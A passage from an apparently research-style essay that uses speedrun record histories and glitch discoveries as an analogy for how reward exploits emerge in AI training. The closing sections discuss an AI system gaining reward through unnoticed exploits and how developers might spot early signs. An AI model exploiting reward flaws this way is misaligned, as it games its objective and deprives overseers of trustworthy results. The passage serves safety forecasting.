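To test the method, they fitted it to the first ten records in each category and forecast the sizes of the later improvements. The average error was 0.59%, 23% lower than the 0.77% from forecasting no improvement. With a measure that gives large errors more weight, the reduction was only 4%, from 3.33% to 3.20%. Most of that error came from a few large improvements that every method predicted poorly. The method also beat a forecast of no change when predicting the record eight weeks ahead, with an error of 3.17% against 3.99%.

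Forecasters can therefore predict the regular part of the record but few of the jumps. When Erdil and Sevilla started their test after 20 records instead of 10, the error of the "no change" forecast fell from 3.3% to 1.3%. This suggests that large jumps are more common early in a category's history. They can also come very late, as they did in Ocarina of Time.

The fitted model does allow for some jumps. Actual improvements scatter around the median, with a standard deviation that corresponds to a factor of about 2.9. An improvement ten times the median should therefore occur about once in 64 records, and one a hundred times the median about once in 120,000. Erdil and Sevilla give a similar figure for machine learning benchmarks, expecting an improvement ten times the size of recent ones about once in 50. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* describes large sudden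 improvements as infrequent but not ruled out.

The August 2007 drop in Super Mario 64 was unusually large even compared with this. With average coefficients, the model gives a median improvement of 1.9% after the fifth record. The actual improvement was about 43 times as large on the same logarithmic measure, which the model would produce about once in 5,000 cases. The comparison is rough because the model describes human records and the Mario runs were tool-assisted. The model is also largely untested for deviations this large. Erdil and Sevilla found that errors of about sevenfold were as common as expected, but their 1,481 forecasts were too few to check a 1-in-5,000 event.

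They also noticed a few categories in which slow progress suddenly sped up. They left these trend breaks out of the model because there were too few to study, and no category appeared to have more than one.

The way players define categories probably hides other jumps. Erdil and Sevilla treat each category as a separate series, but players often respond to a powerful glitch by creating a new category or banning the glitch from an old one. Human runs of Super Mario 64 have separate categories for 120, 70, 16, 1 and 0 stars. If we split the tool-assisted history the same way, the 501-second drop disappears, because the last 16-star run and the first 1-star run belong to different series. The power law may describe the refinement of known exploits better than the discovery of new ones.

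### More attempts or better searchers

In speedrunning, a larger search budget would mean more players and more practice, while better tools and a better understanding of the program would add capability. Record times alone don't separate the two, but Erdil and Sevilla rule out the simplest version of the search-budget explanation.

Suppose every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution, and players make attempts at a constant rate. A record that beats 90% of attempts takes ten more attempts to beat, on average. The new record typically beats 95% of attempts, so the next one takes 20. In the long run, the wait grows by a factor of about 2.7 per record, and the twentieth record would take around 22,000 times as long as the tenth. In the real data, the waits between records stay constant or grow slowly.

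The search must therefore have changed along the way. The change could still have been in the number of attempts, if enough new players joined. Erdil and Sevilla point out that one can fit any record history by freely choosing the rate of attempts and the distribution, so a good fit would explain very little.

The discovery of code execution in Ocarina of Time is clearer evidence for the effect of better searchers. Players saw a similar oddity with another item in 2007 but could not explain it, and more play alone did not lead them to code execution over the next 12 years. By 2019, they had much better tools for inspecting the game's memory, and they went from the first video to code execution in about a month.

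The tool-assisted route also shows how hard the exploit would be to find by trial and error. The player has to drop a rock at an angle within a range of 44 values out of 65,536. Two other angles must together form one exact 32-bit processor instruction. With random angles, all three would be right about once in 6.4 trillion attempts, and the player would still need the correct items, memory layout and button presses. Other routes exist, so the chance of finding some version is higher. But the route's designers didn't need luck with the angles, because they could read the program's instructions and work out the right values.

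A former record holder told Digital Trends that code execution always requires both precise control over some part of memory and a way to make the game run what is stored there. The 2019 glitch made the second much easier. As with the six-step exploit, runners saved no time until both were in place.

Tools also let people search more. The maker of the 6:37 run estimates that it took about 20,000 returns to a saved state. The run's designers also used simulation tools to look for a memory setup that would avoid two slow detours, but found none. But ordinary play still produces discoveries, and rare accidents become more likely when many people play. Scott (2024), in *Pure Luck (and Glitch Hunting) Shaves Minutes off the Most Competitive Ocarina*, reports that in January 2024 a runner accidentally found a faster route in an Ocarina of Time category that bans the 2019 glitch and had 1,135 recorded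 runners.

A tool-assisted player is a stronger optimizer than a human on the same game, so we can compare what the two find. Cook and colleagues note that players at first considered many tricks in Super Mario Bros. possible only with tools. Some later became possible for humans because runners got better or somebody found another way to trigger them. Super Mario World's jump to the credits also appeared in an emulator before anyone performed it on a console. Tool-assisted runs have therefore been a useful guide to what human runners might do later.

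This is evidence for testing with the strongest optimizer available, but developers need to predict in the opposite direction, from the weaker searcher to the stronger, and those forecasts can be badly wrong. Under the timing rules that human runners use, the best official tool-assisted run of Ocarina of Time before 2020 took 16:57.69, according to TASVideos. The human record of 16:58.366 was less than a second slower. An unofficial tool-assisted run was about a minute faster. *Ocarina of Time Beaten in Under 10 Minutes* (Crombie, 2020) reported on February 1, 2020 that players had finished in under ten minutes, which none of the earlier times gave reason to expect. Two searchers can get similar results because both have missed the same exploit.

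### Searching for glitches with AI

Tool-assisted runs have mostly been manual work. Cook and colleagues stress that the people who make these runs write and adjust the inputs by hand, without AI search, although some use scripts for particular problems. One player quoted by Karnofsky spent many years on a Mega Man 2 run that was 28 seconds faster than the previous one, and needed other people's automated searches to solve parts of it.

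In November 2025, Cook and colleagues described speedrunning as largely unstudied in research on game-playing AI. They tried a very simple search on a practice version of the platform game Celeste. Spikes in this game kill the player only if the player is moving towards them, so a player can jump through them from below, land on them and jump again. Their program generated random inputs on every fifth frame and scored the results. It rediscovered this trick after a short series of runs.

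Brute search succeeded here, but on an easy problem. The researchers chose a level built to teach the trick, and they warn that rediscovering a known glitch is different from finding a new one. A search for another way across the spikes would need to exclude the known one, which is hard because a player can perform the same trick with many different inputs. A new glitch may also have no obvious use at first, like the boomerang that turned an object into a door.

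Many game-playing agents could not have found the most powerful glitches however long they searched, because researchers restrict what the agents can do. Runners of Resident Evil 7 change the frame rate in the settings menu several times during a run, but Cook and colleagues know of no AI agent with access to a game's settings. In one Mario competition, agents chose an action 25 times per second. The original game runs at about 60 frames per second, and some tricks need an input on one exact frame. Modern coding agents can read a program's instructions and write their own search tools, so they are more like the people who found the 2019 glitch than like these game-playing agents.

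### How far the analogy goes

Runners use old versions of games that nobody patches. This makes the histories easier to interpret, because a sudden drop in the record time can't be due to a change in the program. It also gives exploits far longer to develop than they would have in a training environment whose developers fix the flaws they notice. If Nintendo had removed the backwards long jump from the game after its first use, it would not have had its second in 2007.

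A list of world records also omits the unsuccessful attempts and the months that people spent on glitches that led nowhere. Without those numbers, we can't estimate how likely each attempt is to find an exploit, or tell whether a game with no known exploits is sound or has simply had less attention.

The data come disproportionately from popular games. Erdil and Sevilla started with the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com and kept only categories with at least 50 records. Their results changed little when they included 53 categories from the 1,000 most popular games, but they still required 50 records. A game might never reach 50 records if somebody found a way to jump to the credits early on, leaving little to compete over.

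A run's time can't fall below zero, so an exploit in a 42-second run can save at most 42 seconds. A proxy with no upper limit, such as simulated profit, could jump much further. Speedrun histories also can't be used to estimate how much damage a similar exploit would do elsewhere, because a run that skips the whole game hurts nobody.

Finally, runners want exploits and are proud of finding them. They post videos of unexplained glitches, publish instructions and ask others for help, which is why the warning signs of the 2020 record were public months in advance. An AI system in training gets its reward whether or not anyone understands how it scored, so the developer would have to look for similar signs in its attempts, including odd behavior that has not yet raised the score.
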